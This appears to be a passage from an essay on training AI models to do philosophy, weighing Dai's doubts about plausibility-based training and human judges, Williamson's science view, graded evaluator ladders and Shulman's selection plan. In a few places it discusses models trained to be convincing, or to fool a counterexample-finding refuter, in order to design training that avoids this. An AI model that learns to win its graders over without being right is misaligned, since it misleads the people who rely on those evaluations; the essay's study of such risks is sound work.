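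Dai mainly warns against training models to give answers that people find plausible. People who start out confused can end up convinced by incompatible philosophies, depending on the path they take, as the differences between analytic, continental and non-Western philosophy suggest. Training a model to be convincing therefore gives little assurance that it will reach the truth. Dai would prefer to train the model some other way, have an independent reason to expect it to be good at philosophy, and use plausibility only to detect errors.

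It is hard to say how a model could be trained without relying on what seems plausible. A model that imitates philosophers copies what they already find plausible, and a reward for consistency favours one kind of plausibility. People also choose among their own ideas partly by how good they seem.

Still, refuters would suit Dai's proposal well. If a refuter's results never affect the reward, training doesn't teach the model to fool it, and a genuine counterexample is a sign that something has gone wrong. This protection weakens if developers keep training new models until the refuter finds no counterexamples. If a bad model has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten bad models passes is about 65%.

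Dai also doubts that people are good enough judges. The discussion of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) cites as evidence how many professional philosophers favour "two-boxing" in Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who take one box nearly always end up richer. Two-boxers reply that the money is already in place, so taking both boxes always gets you an extra thousand. Each side thinks the case refutes the other's theory of rational choice, and a judge from either side would reward refuters for agreeing with that side.

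Dai therefore wants a theory of how philosophical reasoning should work. People who accepted the theory would have a reason to trust an AI that followed it, even when they couldn't judge its conclusions.

### If philosophy is like other sciences

Timothy Williamson considers philosophy a science, though not a natural one, according to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026). He thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. In his view, epistemologists study knowledge itself, just as ornithologists study birds and not the word "bird", and they make progress through thousands of small contributions rather than through a few visionaries. If he is right, AI that can do other sciences should be able to do philosophy, and many copies of a model could work on different parts of a problem at once.

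The post tentatively sides with Dai, who replied that mathematics and science have formal models of how they work and philosophy has nothing remotely similar. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for making predictions that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives simpler ones more weight. Dai thinks we understand the nature of mathematics and science much better than the nature of philosophy, and that this helps us make faster progress in them and build AI that is good at them.

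This is a fair challenge to Williamson, but it doesn't show that philosophy is a different kind of activity. Mathematicians proved theorems for over two thousand years before modern formal logic existed, and no computer can fully carry out Solomonoff induction. For training AI, the more important difference is that mathematicians can check proofs and scientists can run experiments, while philosophers lack a comparable check even if Williamson is right about everything else.

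On Williamson's view, training on refutation would teach a model one scientific method among several, and he thinks this method has already led philosophers to overfit their theories. Thousands of copies of a model could easily divide up the search for counterexamples and produce far more cases than anyone would have time to assess.

How much a verdict is worth depends on what epistemologists are studying. If they are studying knowledge itself, people's verdicts are fallible evidence about it. But if, as Carlsmith thinks possible, there is no fact beyond how we would extend the concept on reflection, our considered verdicts help to set the standard. A judge that predicts them accurately would then be much closer to measuring the right thing.

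### Going beyond human judges

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. One of its proposals is a ladder of evaluators, in which human philosophers grade models on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to train a better model, which then grades the next one, and so on. The plan relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can write. For example, many readers can tell that Parfit is very good but can't match him.

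Bentham's Bulldog admits that this ability might run out at some level, and that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well without ever agreeing. Dai's doubts about human judges apply to the first step. Mistakes could also accumulate. If each generation has an independent 90% chance of grading well enough to improve the next, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 35%. The essay suggests training several models separately and trusting the conclusions they converge on, but models that learned from the same text may share mistakes.

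Counterexamples are a good place to start such a ladder because good ones are much easier to recognise than to find. One of the essay's examples of philosophical knowledge is that average utilitarianism is wrong. On this theory, the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. A standard objection is that if everyone were in agony, adding people in slightly less agony would count as an improvement. A grader can see why this is a strong objection without having a moral theory. Grading a new moral theory is much harder, so models might improve much faster at refutation than at other philosophical work.

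The essay considers another plan, arguably the most promising, from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent models to reason in different ways. One might rely on verdicts about particular cases, while another put more weight on simplicity. The developers would then ask whichever model did best on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the best way of reasoning about checkable questions may not be the best for philosophy. In ethics, a model may also need the right starting intuitions, and success in physics wouldn't show that it had them.

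Shulman's plan could help teach models to weigh a counterexample against a theory's merits, which a reward for refutation doesn't teach. Developers could give models scientific data that included some faulty measurements, and see whether it works better to abandon a theory at the first conflict or to keep it for a while. But the answer would depend on the subject. In mathematics, a confirmed counterexample is final, so it's best to give up the conjecture at once. Astronomers who did the same would have given up Newton's theory when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit. A model chosen for its record in mathematics might therefore give too much weight to philosophical verdicts. One chosen for its record with faulty data would give them about the right weight only if they are wrong about as often as the measurements were, and nobody knows how often that is.
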